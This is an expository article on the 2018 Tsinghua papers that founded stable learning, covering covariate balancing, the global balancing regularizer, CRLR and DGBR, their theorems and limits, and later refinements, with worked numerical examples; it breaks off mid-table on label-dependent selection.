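# The origins of Peng Cui's stable learning: causally regularized learning and stable prediction (2018)

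## The prediction problem and the causal tools the authors started from

Stable learning aims to build machine learning models that keep predicting well when new data differ from the training data in ways nobody can know beforehand. It goes back to two papers that Peng Cui of Tsinghua University and his co-authors published in 2018. *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, whose first author was Zheyan Shen, deals mainly with images. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* is by Kuang, Xiong and colleagues.

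Both papers start from covariate balancing, a technique statisticians use to estimate the effect of a single cause, such as a drug, without an experiment. It weights the samples so that people who took the drug and people who did not become comparable in all other respects. The authors applied it to every input feature of a prediction problem at once and fitted a classifier to the weighted samples. They wanted the classifier to use features that affect the outcome in every setting, rather than features that were only correlated with it in the training data.

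### Prediction when the data change

Most machine learning methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. When they don't, the difference is called a distribution shift. In their 2019 tutorial *Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, Cui, Kuang and Li illustrate the problem with cancer survival. A model trained on records from a city hospital, where patients with higher incomes survive more often, uses income to predict survival. It predicts well for new patients at that hospital but poorly at a university hospital, where survival has little to do with income. Each hospital is an environment, which the authors define as a joint distribution of features and outcome.

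Their other recurring example is a classifier that recognises dogs. If most training photographs show dogs on grass, grass is a good predictor of the label "dog", but a classifier that relies on it will fail on a dog in the snow. The dog's nose also predicts the label, whatever the dog is standing on.

The tutorial explains why some correlations are fragile by tracing correlation to three origins. The first is causation, as when summer raises ice cream sales, and correlations of this kind tend to hold up. The second is a common cause. A customer's income may influence both whether a bank offers a financial product and whether the customer accepts it, so offer and acceptance are correlated partly because of income. The third is selection bias, as when dogs and grass are correlated in a set of pictures because of how someone collected them. Selection bias is "agnostic" when the modeller does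 not know what form the resulting shift will take.

Earlier remedies needed data that the 2018 papers do not require. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira introduced in 2000, multiplies the loss on each training sample by the ratio $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that samples that are rare in training but common at test time count for more. Computing this ratio requires some knowledge of the test distribution. Domain adaptation, which adjusts a model from one domain to another, also requires this knowledge.

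Two other families of methods need no test data but require several training environments. Muandet and colleagues' 2013 version of domain generalization learns a representation of the features in which the training domains are similar. Invariant causal prediction, by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), selects a subset of features given which the outcome has the same distribution in every training environment. With records from five hospitals, a subset that relied on income would fail this test, because survival at a given income would differ between hospitals. Kuang and colleagues object that such methods cannot handle a shift that is absent from all the training sets, and that most of them require computation that grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

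The 2018 papers assume a single training set and no test data. Kuang and colleagues define the task as using that one environment to train a model whose error has a small average and a small standard deviation across all environments. Without data from the other environments, they have to assume that the outcome depends on some of the features, the stable ones, in the same way in every environment, and that the remaining noisy features add no information about the outcome once the stable ones are known. A single training set cannot show whether the stable features' relationship to the outcome is the same in every environment. The hospital example satisfies the assumption only if income is a stand-in for something else in the records, perhaps the stage at which doctors found the cancer, that affects survival equally at both hospitals. If income itself matters at one hospital and not at the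 other, the assumption fails.

Where the assumption holds, one only has to estimate the expected outcome given all the features, and the estimate will work everywhere. Kuang and colleagues grant that ordinary least squares can do this with a few discrete features and plenty of data. It is harder when many features matter and samples are scarce. The lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, will then drop features that matter and attribute part of their effect to the features it keeps.

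For example, let $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where both features have variance 1, and let the fitted model keep only $X_1$. Its least-squares coefficient is $1 + \mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)$, which is 1.8 in an environment where the features have a correlation of 0.8 and 0.2 where the correlation is −0.8. A model fitted in the first environment therefore uses a coefficient nine times the least-squares value in the second, although $Y$ depends on the two features in the same way in both. The difference comes from the correlation between the features, which balancing removes.

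### Estimating the effect of one treatment

The simplest case in causal inference has a binary treatment $T$, such as a drug. The units with $T=1$ form the treated group and those with $T=0$ the control group. Every unit has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, but we observe only one of them. The average treatment effect is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. In a randomized experiment, we can estimate it by comparing the mean outcomes of the two groups, because treatment is assigned at random. Outside experiments, the groups may differ before treatment. If older patients take the drug more often and also recover less often, age is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and the difference in mean outcomes mixes the effect of age with the effect of the drug.

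Correcting for this requires two main assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among units with the same observed variables $X$, or $T \perp (Y(0), Y(1)) \mid X$. In practice, the data must include every confounder. Overlap means that every kind of unit has some chance of being in either group, or $0 < P(T=1 \mid X=x) < 1$. If all patients over eighty take the drug, weighting cannot be used to estimate how they would have fared without it.

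The classic method rests on the propensity score $e(x) = P(T=1 \mid X=x)$, the probability that a unit with variables $x$ receives the treatment. Each treated unit gets the weight $1/e(x)$ and each control unit the weight $1/(1-e(x))$. Cui and colleagues work through an example with 100 units in three groups:

| Group | Units | Propensity | Treated | Control | Weight per treated unit | Weight per control unit | Weighted treated | Weighted control |
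|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 1.43 | 3.33 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 32 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 40 | 40 |

Before weighting, group C supplies 8 of the 45 treated units and 32 of the 55 control units. After weighting, the treated and control groups each consist of 10 per cent group A, 50 per cent group B and 40 per cent group C. Suppose that the treatment has no effect, and that 80 per cent of group C recover but only 50 per cent of groups A and B. The unweighted recovery rates are then about 55 per cent among the treated and 67 per cent among the controls, so the treatment looks harmful. With the weights, both rates are 62 per cent.

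The reason this works fits in one line. For the treated units,

$$E\left[\frac{T\,Y}{e(X)}\right] = E\left[\frac{E[T \mid X]\; E[Y(1) \mid X]}{e(X)}\right] = E[Y(1)].$$

Unconfoundedness justifies the split into two factors in the middle step, and overlap prevents division by zero. The same argument for the controls gives $E[Y(0)]$.

But the propensity score is rarely known. Analysts usually estimate it with a logistic regression, and if that model is wrong, so are the weights. Scores close to 0 or 1 are a problem even when they are correct, because a treated unit with a score of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, and the estimate may depend on a handful of such units.

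### Balancing the means directly

One can also skip the propensity score and look straight away for weights that make the two groups alike. For one treatment, Kuang and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{W} \left\| m_1(W) - m_0(W) \right\|_2^2, \qquad m_t(W) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i X_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i}.$$

Here $m_1(W)$ and $m_0(W)$ are the weighted means of the covariates in the treated and control groups. The expression is zero when the means agree for every covariate. Groups with equal means can still have different distributions. For example, a group of sixty-year-olds has the same average age as a group in which half are forty and half are eighty. Adding squares and products of the covariates to $X$ extends the match to variances and interactions, but the weights must then meet more conditions.

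Several variants of covariate balancing existed by 2017. Hainmueller's entropy balancing weights the control group so that chosen moments, such as means, match those of the treated group, while keeping the weights as close to uniform as possible. Approximate residual balancing, by Athey, Imbens and Wager, balances the groups only approximately and uses a regularized regression of the outcome to correct for the remaining imbalance.

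The Tsinghua group's own variant grew out of a complaint about both of these, namely that they balance all variables as if each mattered equally. Kuang, Cui and colleagues, in *Estimating Treatment Effect in the Wild via Differentiated Confounder Balancing*, a paper from 2017, estimate the effect on the treated units and put weights on the controls only. If the untreated outcome is a linear function of the covariates with coefficients $\alpha_k$, the bias that remains after weighting is, apart from noise,

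$$\sum_k \alpha_k \left( \bar{X}_{k}^{\,\text{treated}} - \sum_{j:T_j=0} W_j X_{j,k} \right).$$

The harm from an imbalance in a covariate therefore depends on the size of its coefficient $\alpha_k$, and there is none when $\alpha_k = 0$. Their algorithm learns these coefficients together with the sample weights and concentrates the balancing on the covariates with large coefficients.

They tested it on a job training programme in the United States. In a randomized experiment, the programme had raised participants' 1978 earnings by 1,794 dollars on average. The researchers replaced the experiment's control group with 15,992 people from a population survey and tried to recover that figure using ten background variables.

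| Method | Estimated effect (dollars) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | −8,471 | 374 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | −4,481 | 971 |
| Entropy balancing | 1,535 | 995 |
| Approximate residual balancing | 1,537 | 996 |
| Differentiated confounder balancing | 1,958 | 728 |

All three balancing methods give estimates close to the true effect, while propensity weighting gets the sign wrong. The ranking among the three is less certain, because the new method's error is less than 100 dollars smaller than those of the other two, and the estimates vary by 700 dollars or more.

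In a companion paper, *Treatment Effect Estimation with Data-Driven Variable Decomposition*, Kuang, Cui and colleagues (2017) separated confounders from adjustment variables, which help predict the outcome but do not influence the treatment. Using the adjustment variables makes the estimated effect less noisy.

### From effects to predictions

All this work was still aimed at estimating effects. Kuang and colleagues moved towards prediction in the last experiment of their 2017 balancing paper. They used data on an advertisement for Longchamp handbags that ran in the Chinese messaging app WeChat in September 2015. The data covered 14,891 users who had clicked "Like" and 93,108 who had clicked "Dislike", with 56 features for each user, including age, number of friends and type of phone. The researchers took each feature in turn as the treatment and the others as covariates, estimated its effect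 on the reaction, and ranked the features by the size of that effect. They then used the top few to predict reactions.

Features they chose this way gave better predictions than features from two standard correlation-based selection methods, and even the weaker causal estimators beat both. The authors attributed this to selection bias between training and test data, but they did not test that explanation separately, and the evidence comes from one campaign. Still, the result gave them a reason to think that estimated effects could be more useful for prediction than correlations.

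The procedure was indirect, however, because it took 56 separate estimates, each with its own sample weights, before the predictor could be built. Existing balancing methods also required the analyst to know which variable was the treatment, but in a prediction problem any feature might be a cause. The 2018 papers replace the separate sets of weights with a single set that balances all features together.

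The image paper came out first, as a preprint, but was the second to appear at a conference. Shen and co-authors (2017) posted it as *On Image Classification: Correlation v.s. Causality* on 22 August 2017, five days after the end of the KDD data mining conference where the group presented differentiated balancing. The abstract already describes Causally Regularized Logistic Regression (CRLR), an algorithm that views each image feature as a treatment and reweights the samples so that the remaining features have similar distributions at each level of that feature. The abstract covers only images, but under its later title the paper addressed selection bias in general and also included experiments on synthetic and advertising data. It appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2018, after *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* had appeared at KDD in London, which ran from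 19 to 23 August.

Cui, Kuang and Bo Li, who worked on both 2018 papers, came from Tsinghua, Cui and Kuang from computer science and Li from the school of economics and management. From September 2017 Kuang spent a year as a visiting student in Susan Athey's group at Stanford. Athey, of Stanford's business school, and Ruoxuan Xiong, of its department of management science and engineering, joined them as co-authors of the KDD paper, whose long version lists Kuang and Xiong as equal contributors. Athey brought experience with approximate residual balancing. But the preprint of August 2017 already contained the idea of treating every feature as a treatment, before Kuang's year at Stanford began.

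## Global balancing: one set of sample weights for all features

Balancing each of $p$ features separately in a data set of $n$ samples takes $p \times n$ weights, or about six million for the 56 features and 107,999 users of the WeChat experiment. In *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2018) call this infeasible when there are many features. Besides adding computing time, separate balancing gives each user 56 weights, whereas a classifier needs a single weight per user for training.

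### The regularizer

To find one set of $n$ weights that serves every feature, both 2018 papers use a regularizer, a term that the learning algorithm keeps small while it fits the data:

$$R(W) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \left\| \frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W \odot X_{j})}{W^{T}X_{j}} - \frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W \odot (1-X_{j}))}{W^{T}(1-X_{j})} \right\|_2^2 .$$

All features are binary, so $X_j$ is a column of $n$ zeros and ones that records which samples have feature $j$. $X_{-j}$ is the feature matrix with column $j$ set to zero, and $W$ is the column of sample weights. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $W \odot X_j$ keeps the weights of the samples that have feature $j$ and replaces the rest with zeros.

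In the first fraction, the denominator is the total weight of the samples with feature $j$. The numerator has one entry for each other feature $k$, the total weight of the samples with both $j$ and $k$. The fraction therefore gives, for each $k$, the weighted share of samples with $j$ that also have $k$. The second fraction gives the same shares among samples without $j$. The squared norm adds up the squared differences between the two sets of shares over all $k$, and the outer sum takes each feature as the treatment once. Each summand is the one-treatment balancing criterion, except that all $p$ summands share the same $W$.

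An example dataset has 100 images and two features, a dog's nose and grass. With or without grass, the label is "dog" with probability 0.9 if the nose is present and 0.1 if it is absent.

| Images | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and grass | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Nose only | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Grass only | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Neither | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |

Before weighting, 40 of the 50 images with a nose show grass, compared with 10 of the 50 without a nose. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the squared difference is 0.36. Taking grass as the treatment adds another 0.36, so the regularizer starts at 0.72. With the weights in the table, grass appears in half of the weighted images with a nose and half of those without, so the regularizer is 0.

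Grass is now uncorrelated with the label. Before weighting, the chance of "dog" is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ with grass and 0.26 without it. After weighting, it is 0.5 in both cases. The chance of "dog" given a nose is still 0.9, because all images with the same features have the same weight. Kuang and colleagues point out that one could then find the stable features by checking, one at a time, which features still correlate with the outcome.

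### Weights that make the features independent

The example has a perfect solution, and Theorem 2 of the KDD paper states when one exists in general. The condition is overlap for every feature: whatever values the other features take, feature $j$ can be either present or absent. It follows that all $2^p$ combinations of features have a positive probability. One can start from any combination that occurs and flip one feature at a time, and overlap guarantees that each new combination can occur too. The theorem then says that with a fixed number of features and a growing number of samples, the weights

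$$W_i = \frac{1}{P(X_i)}$$

bring the regularizer to zero, where $P(X_i)$ is the probability of the combination of features that sample $i$ has.

The proof is a counting argument. A combination $x$ appears about $nP(x)$ times among $n$ samples, and each appearance has weight $1/P(x)$, so its total weight is about $n$ however common or rare it is. Of the $2^p$ combinations, $2^{p-1}$ contain feature $j$, and half of those also contain feature $k$. Among samples with $j$, the weighted share that also have $k$ therefore tends to one half. The same is true among samples without $j$, so every difference in the regularizer tends to zero.

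Proposition 3 covers finite data sets. If every combination appears at least once, replacing $P(x)$ with the observed frequency gives exact balance. The weights of 2.5 and 10 are examples, since they equal 1/0.4 and 1/0.1. Weighting this way makes the distribution uniform, so each combination has probability $1/2^p$. This is the product of $p$ marginal probabilities of one half, so all the features are mutually independent.

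For binary features, a regularizer of zero guarantees only that each pair of features is independent, because it compares two features at a time. Suppose a third feature, a collar, appears in exactly those images that show either a nose or grass but not both, and that the four combinations of nose and grass are equally common. Half of the images with a collar show a nose, and so do half of those without. The same holds for every other pair, so the regularizer is zero with equal weights, although nose and grass together determine the collar completely. If the outcome depended on an interaction between two stable features, a noisy feature like this collar could stay correlated with the outcome even after perfect pairwise balancing. As with a single treatment, one can balance interactions too.

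The weights in Theorem 2 are also not the only ones that work, and they can be needlessly uneven because they push every feature to a frequency of one half. If 5 per cent of images contain a collar, independently of everything else, there is nothing to balance, yet $1/P(x)$ would weight those images up to half the sample. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses gentler weights in its existence proof, the product of the features' separate densities divided by their joint density. These make the features independent without changing the frequency of each.

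Their algorithm, Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), extends global balancing to continuous features by penalizing the weighted covariance of each pair of features. For binary features, this covariance is the difference in shares multiplied by $q_j(1-q_j)$, where $q_j$ is the weighted frequency of feature $j$, so the same weights make both zero. Many sets of weights can reduce the covariance penalty equally well, so DWR also penalizes the variance of the weights to select one.

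### When combinations are missing

Real data rarely contain every combination. Lemma 5 of the KDD paper addresses this with the number $m$ of combinations that do not appear. It concerns weights that give each remaining combination the same total weight, and the largest difference $\alpha$ between any two shares that the regularizer compares. In simplified form, the bound is

$$\alpha \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{m}{2^{p}-2m} & \text{if } m \le 2^{p-2}, \\[2ex] \dfrac{2^{p-2}}{3\cdot 2^{p-2}-m} & \text{if } 2^{p-2} < m < 2^{p-1}, \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } m \ge 2^{p-1}. \end{cases}$$

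The bound is 0 when no combinations are missing, one half when a quarter are missing, and 1, the largest possible difference in shares, once half are missing. If the ten grass-only images were removed from the example, a quarter of the combinations would be missing. Half of the weighted images with a nose would then show grass, and none of those without a nose would, so the difference would be exactly one half.

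With 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. A data set of 4,000 samples contains at most 4,000 of them, so the bound stays at 1. Lowering it would take at least 524,289 samples, all different. The most favourable pairing in the paper's main synthetic experiments is 4,000 samples and 20 features, so the lemma gives no guarantee about the balance in any of them.

The balance can still be good. The lemma states its values as equalities, but the proof only shows that they are upper bounds. In the collar example, four of the eight combinations are missing and the bound is 1, but the actual imbalance is 0. Pairwise balance is also a much weaker condition than independence. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, so 4,000 adjustable weights are more than enough to satisfy the 190 conditions, provided the data allow a solution with non-negative weights.

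Some weights can also make the regularizer small while being useless for training the classifier. Without the grass-only images, an optimizer could put nearly all the weight on the ten images that show only a nose. Almost every weighted image would then have a nose and no grass, so both differences would approach zero and the classifier would have almost nothing to compare. Limiting the unevenness of the weights prevents this.

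Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that "overlap is a strong assumption". They concede that weights that balance the features exactly are not available in real data with many features, and make the weaker claim that balancing reduces the covariance among features. For their advertising data they kept only features that between 20 and 80 per cent of users had. This removes very rare and very common features, but does not ensure that every combination of the remaining features occurs. One-hot encoding, which Shen and colleagues suggest for categorical features, rules overlap out. It creates a binary indicator for each category, and two indicators for the same feature can never both equal 1, however much data is collected.

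### The cost in variance

Even where balance is possible, it uses up data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

which is $n$ when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single sample takes over. If the individual terms have variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, as *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and imbalanced data sets, notes. In the nose-and-grass example the weights sum to 400 and their squares to 2,500, so the effective sample size is $160{,}000/2{,}500 = 64$. The standard error of a weighted average is then 25 per cent larger than with 100 equally weighted images.

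One can stop short of full balance. If the rare images get a weight of 6.67 instead of 10, most of the imbalance disappears at a little over half the cost:

| Weight, common images | Weight, rare images | Regularizer | Chance of "dog" with grass | Chance of "dog" without grass | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 6.67 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 80 |
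| 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 64 |

Both 2018 papers limit the sum of squared weights to control this trade-off. For weights that sum to 1, a limit of 1/80 guarantees an effective sample size of at least 80.

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, let the analyst set the minimum effective sample size directly. Their procedure caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over the other samples until the effective sample size reaches that minimum. They regard a single set of weights for all features as statistically challenging and often too computationally demanding, so they return to separate weights for each feature. This is practical because they build the weighting into methods such as decision trees, which consider one feature at each split. Their main aim is to measure each feature's importance, so they do not need a single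 weighted training set.

Balancing sharply reduces the effective sample size when features are strongly correlated. Suppose 49 images show both a nose and fur, 49 show neither, and only two show one without the other. Balancing the two features gives those two images half of the total weight and reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 8.

In this case the sacrifice is probably unnecessary. Nose and fur are both stable features, so a classifier that uses both can rely on them in every environment, however strongly they are correlated. Only their correlations with noisy features such as grass do harm. The correlation between two stable features matters only if a model drops one of them, like the lasso in the earlier example with $Y = X_1 + X_2$, because the remaining coefficient then depends on that correlation. Global balancing removes all correlations alike because it has no information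 about which features are stable. *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020), by members of the Tsinghua group, addresses this problem by removing correlations between groups of features and leaving those within a group alone. However, it needs data from several labelled environments to form the groups, while the 2018 methods were designed to work without such data.

### Sparing the stable features

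Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, try to learn from a single environment which correlations to spare. Their algorithm, SVI, alternates between two steps. It first finds weights that reduce the covariances, as DWR does. It then fits a predictor to the weighted data with a penalty on the number of features used, which yields for each feature $i$ an estimated probability $\mu_i$ that it is stable. In the next round the weights minimize

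$$\sum_{i \ne j} \left( (1-\mu_i\mu_j)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j; W) \right)^2 .$$

If two features each have a probability of 0.9, their covariance is multiplied by 0.19 and then squared, so the pair contributes less than 4 per cent of what it would without the factor. For a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 0.91, so most of the penalty on their correlation remains. At the end, the algorithm discards features with low probabilities and fits a new model to the others.

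The selection step also makes imperfect balance more tolerable. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the lasso almost certainly picks out the stable features if their correlations with the unstable ones are weak enough, even if they are not zero.

They tested SVI on synthetic data in which the stable features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, a hard case for global balancing. The effective sample size under DWR fell to as little as a tenth of the actual one. The table gives the prediction error averaged over test environments with different selection biases:

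| Method | 1,000 samples | 1,500 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.428 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.421 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.388 | 0.380 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.369 | 0.357 |

With 1,000 samples, DWR had a higher error than unweighted regression, both on average and in the worst environment, though its error varied about half as much between environments (a standard deviation of 0.043 against 0.084). SVI had the lowest average error throughout. Most of its advantage over DWR came from selecting features. A single round of SVI, which still weights the samples to decorrelate all features, reduced the error from DWR's 0.586 to 0.374. Later rounds, which leave the correlations among stable features in place, accounted for the remaining 0.018. The weights also contributed, since selection without them gave an error of 0.498.

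### Averaging several sets of weights

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, keep the balancing criterion and reduce the noise in the weights. They run the same weighting algorithm ten times from different random starting points and average the ten sets of weights. Unlike SVI, this method does not use the outcome to find the weights, and the ten runs can be done in parallel.

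Averaging the weights from several runs works because the balancing problem has many solutions. If every weighted mean and every weighted covariance must be zero, each requirement is a linear equation in the weights, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Once the number of samples $n$ exceeds $p(p+1)/2 + 1$, which is 211 for $p = 20$ features, there are infinitely many solutions if there are any. Averaging also evens out the weights, because a sample that gets a large weight in one run may get a small one in another.

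The gain depends on how much the runs differ. For $K$ runs, the expected squared error of the averaged weights is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{variance} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{covariance between runs}.$$

More runs reduce the variance term but cannot remove a bias or error that all runs share. In the experiments, using more than ten runs made almost no difference.

On synthetic data with the same strong correlations among stable features and 1,000 samples, averaging lowered DWR's error from 0.600 to 0.507, which was still worse than the 0.393 of ordinary least squares, which uses no weights. With 15,000 samples, DWR with averaging did slightly better than ordinary least squares, with an error of 0.375 against 0.382. Averaging also lowered SVI's error with 1,000 samples, from 0.376 to 0.359. The paper describes DWR without its original penalty on uneven weights, and that penalty may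 have achieved some of the same improvement in a single run.

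## From weights to a predictor: the two algorithms and their guarantee

Neither 2018 paper computes balancing weights first and trains a classifier on them afterwards. Both search for the sample weights and the classifier's coefficients together. In the image paper, Shen and colleagues minimize

$$\begin{aligned} J(W,\beta) = {} & \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i \log\left(1+e^{(1-2Y_i)\,x_i\beta}\right) + \lambda_1 R(W) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} W_i^2 \\ & + \lambda_3 \sum_{j} \beta_j^2 + \lambda_4 \sum_{j} |\beta_j| + \lambda_5\Big(\sum_{i} W_i - 1\Big)^2 \end{aligned}$$

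over non-negative weights $W$ and coefficients $\beta$. This is Causally Regularized Logistic Regression (CRLR). The first term is the logistic loss, the usual measure of fit for a classifier that outputs probabilities, with each sample's loss multiplied by its weight. $R(W)$ is the balancing regularizer. The penalty on the squared weights protects the effective sample size, and the two penalties on $\beta$ keep the coefficients small and set some of them to zero. The last term holds the sum of the weights near 1. Without it, the algorithm could remove the loss by setting every weight to zero.

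Global Balancing Regression (GBR), the simpler of the two algorithms in the KDD paper, has the same objective in different notation.

### Training weights and coefficients together

The algorithm alternates between two steps until $J$ stops falling. One step fixes the weights and fits $\beta$ by weighted logistic regression with penalties. The other fixes $\beta$ and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, writing each weight as a square, $W_i = \omega_i^2$, to keep it non-negative.

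Each iteration takes $O(np^2)$ operations, because the regularizer treats each of $p$ features as the treatment in turn and compares up to $p$ other features over $n$ samples. For the WeChat data, that is on the order of 340 million operations. In their 2019 tutorial, Cui and colleagues give $O(np)$ per iteration for differentiated balancing with one treatment, so balancing $p$ features separately would also take $O(np^2)$. Global balancing therefore reduces the number of weights, but the number of operations per iteration remains of the same order.

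Shen and colleagues chose joint training over a two-step method that first selects causal features and then fits a classifier to them. They object that its result depends heavily on the feature-selection threshold and that the separate steps are hard to optimize. These objections apply to selecting features first and don't rule out computing the weights first and then fitting a classifier to all the features, as later papers did.

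Joint training also lets the algorithm reduce $J$ by giving less weight to samples that the current classifier predicts badly, because the weights multiply the loss. A sample whose true label has a predicted probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, against 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.9, so the loss term pushes its weight down about 22 times as hard. The trained weights thus depend on the labels, whereas the weights in the papers' proofs depend only on the features. In the nose-and-grass example, 90 per cent of images with a nose are dogs. Halving the weight of the other 10 per cent would raise the weighted share of dogs to about 95 per cent and make the classifier overconfident. A large $\lambda_1$ limits this effect but does not eliminate it.

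### Balancing encoded features

With many features and few samples, GBR may fail to find good weights, and a logistic regression on the raw features misses interactions. Kuang and colleagues therefore add an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. They call the resulting algorithm Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR).

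Let $\phi$ be the encoder, a stack of layers that each apply a linear map and then a sigmoid function. DGBR replaces the balancing term with

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \left\| \frac{\phi(X_{-j})^{T}(W \odot X_{j})}{W^{T}X_{j}} - \frac{\phi(X_{-j})^{T}(W \odot (1-X_{j}))}{W^{T}(1-X_{j})} \right\|_2^2 .$$

The treatments are still the original features. For each feature $j$, the algorithm sets that feature to zero in every sample, encodes the remaining features, and compares the weighted average code of the samples that had the feature with that of the samples that did not. The objective also includes the weighted reconstruction error, which penalizes an encoder that gives every sample the same code. Such an encoder would achieve perfect balance but be useless for prediction.

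The classifier takes the code $\phi(X_i)$ as its input, so its coefficients no longer correspond to individual features. Training updates the weights, the coefficients and the network's parameters in turn. Kuang and colleagues give the time complexity of each iteration as $O(npd)$, where $d$ is the width of the largest hidden layer. An iteration therefore takes less computation than one of GBR's if that layer has fewer units than there are features.

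They argue that compression makes overlap easier to satisfy and extreme weights less likely, citing the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For any $n$ points and any $0 < \epsilon < 1/2$, the lemma guarantees a map into $k = O(\epsilon^{-2}\log n)$ dimensions that multiplies the squared distance between any two points by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. This shows that a shorter description can preserve the geometry of the data when $p$ is large enough, but not that a sigmoid auto-encoder will find such a map. The guaranteed dimension is also not small at the scale of the paper's experiments, some of which have only 20 features. For 4,000 samples, $\epsilon^{-2}\ln n$ is above 33 for every permitted $\epsilon$, even before multiplying by the constant in the bound.

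The lemma also gives no reason to expect better overlap. A map that preserves distances gives different codes to samples that differ. If no image without a nose matches a given nose image in all its other features, none will match it in code either. Overlap improves only if the encoder merges samples that were different, and those differences may include a confounder. Compression does reduce the number of conditions the weights must meet, since they have to balance the components of a short code instead of $p-1$ features.

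### Why balancing should remove noisy features

The theoretical guarantee rests on the assumption that separates the stable features $S$ from the noisy features $V$. Formally, Assumption 1 of the KDD paper requires that in every environment $e$

$$P^e(Y=y \mid S=s, V=v) = P^e(Y=y \mid S=s) = P(y \mid s).$$

Proposition 4 then states that $Y$ and $V$ are independent in perfectly balanced data. Let $P'$ be the distribution after weighting by $1/P(x)$. These weights depend only on the features, so among samples with the same features the proportion with each label does not change, and $P'(y \mid s,v) = P^e(y \mid s,v)$. By Assumption 1, this equals $P(y \mid s)$. Balancing makes $S$ and $V$ independent, so $P'(s \mid v) = P'(s)$. Together,

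$$P'(y \mid v) = \sum_s P'(y \mid s,v)\,P'(s \mid v) = \sum_s P(y \mid s)\,P'(s) = P'(y).$$

Only stable features can still correlate with the outcome. Kuang and colleagues conclude that GBR will learn $P(y \mid s)$ given enough data, because logistic regression is consistent, meaning its estimates converge to the true values. That holds only if the true log-odds are a linear function of the features.

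Theorem 7 covers DGBR when the balance is imperfect. It assumes that training stops updating the weights at some point and continues with the classifier and the encoder. With high probability, the expected loss of the trained model is then at most the sum of four terms:

- the lowest expected loss that any model of this kind could achieve
- a term that grows with the size and flexibility of the network and shrinks with the number of samples
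- a term for the chance of an unlucky sample, which also shrinks as the data grow
- a penalty for imbalance, equal to twice the largest expected loss at any combination of features, multiplied by $\sum_x |\epsilon_x|$

Here $\epsilon_x$ is the difference between the weighted frequency of combination $x$ and the frequency it would have if the features were independent.

The expected loss cannot exceed the largest expected loss at a single combination, so the bound holds trivially once $\sum_x |\epsilon_x|$ reaches one half. With 4,000 samples and 20 features, nearly all combinations are missing from the sample. If each feature has a weighted frequency of one half, the combinations that do occur would have less than 0.4 per cent of the total weight under independence, so the sum is at least 1.99. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for experiments of this size, however well the weights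 balance each pair of features.

The bound also applies only to loss under the balanced distribution, in which the features are independent. A test environment may consist largely of feature combinations that are rare in that distribution. If $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in both, the test loss can exceed the balanced loss by a factor as large as the highest ratio of any combination's test probability to its balanced probability. When the balanced distribution is uniform, this factor is at most 4 for two features but can exceed a million for 20.

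### Features that depend on the label

The proof of Proposition 4 also shows that balancing fails when $V$ helps to predict $Y$ among samples with the same $S$, because weights that depend only on the features cannot change $P(Y \mid X)$. Kuang and colleagues draw three causal diagrams that fit their assumption: $S$ and $V$ independent, $S$ influencing $V$, and $V$ influencing $S$. The label does not influence $V$ in any of them.

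Selection by the label is enough to break the assumption. Let $S$ and $V$ be independent fair coins, and let $Y=1$ with probability 0.9 if $S=1$ and 0.1 if $S=0$. Whoever collects the data keeps a sample with probability 0.8 if $V=Y$ and 0.2 otherwise. The data set then looks like this:

| $S$ | $V$ | Share of samples | Share after balancing | $P(Y=1)$ before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.973 |
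| 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.308 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.027 |

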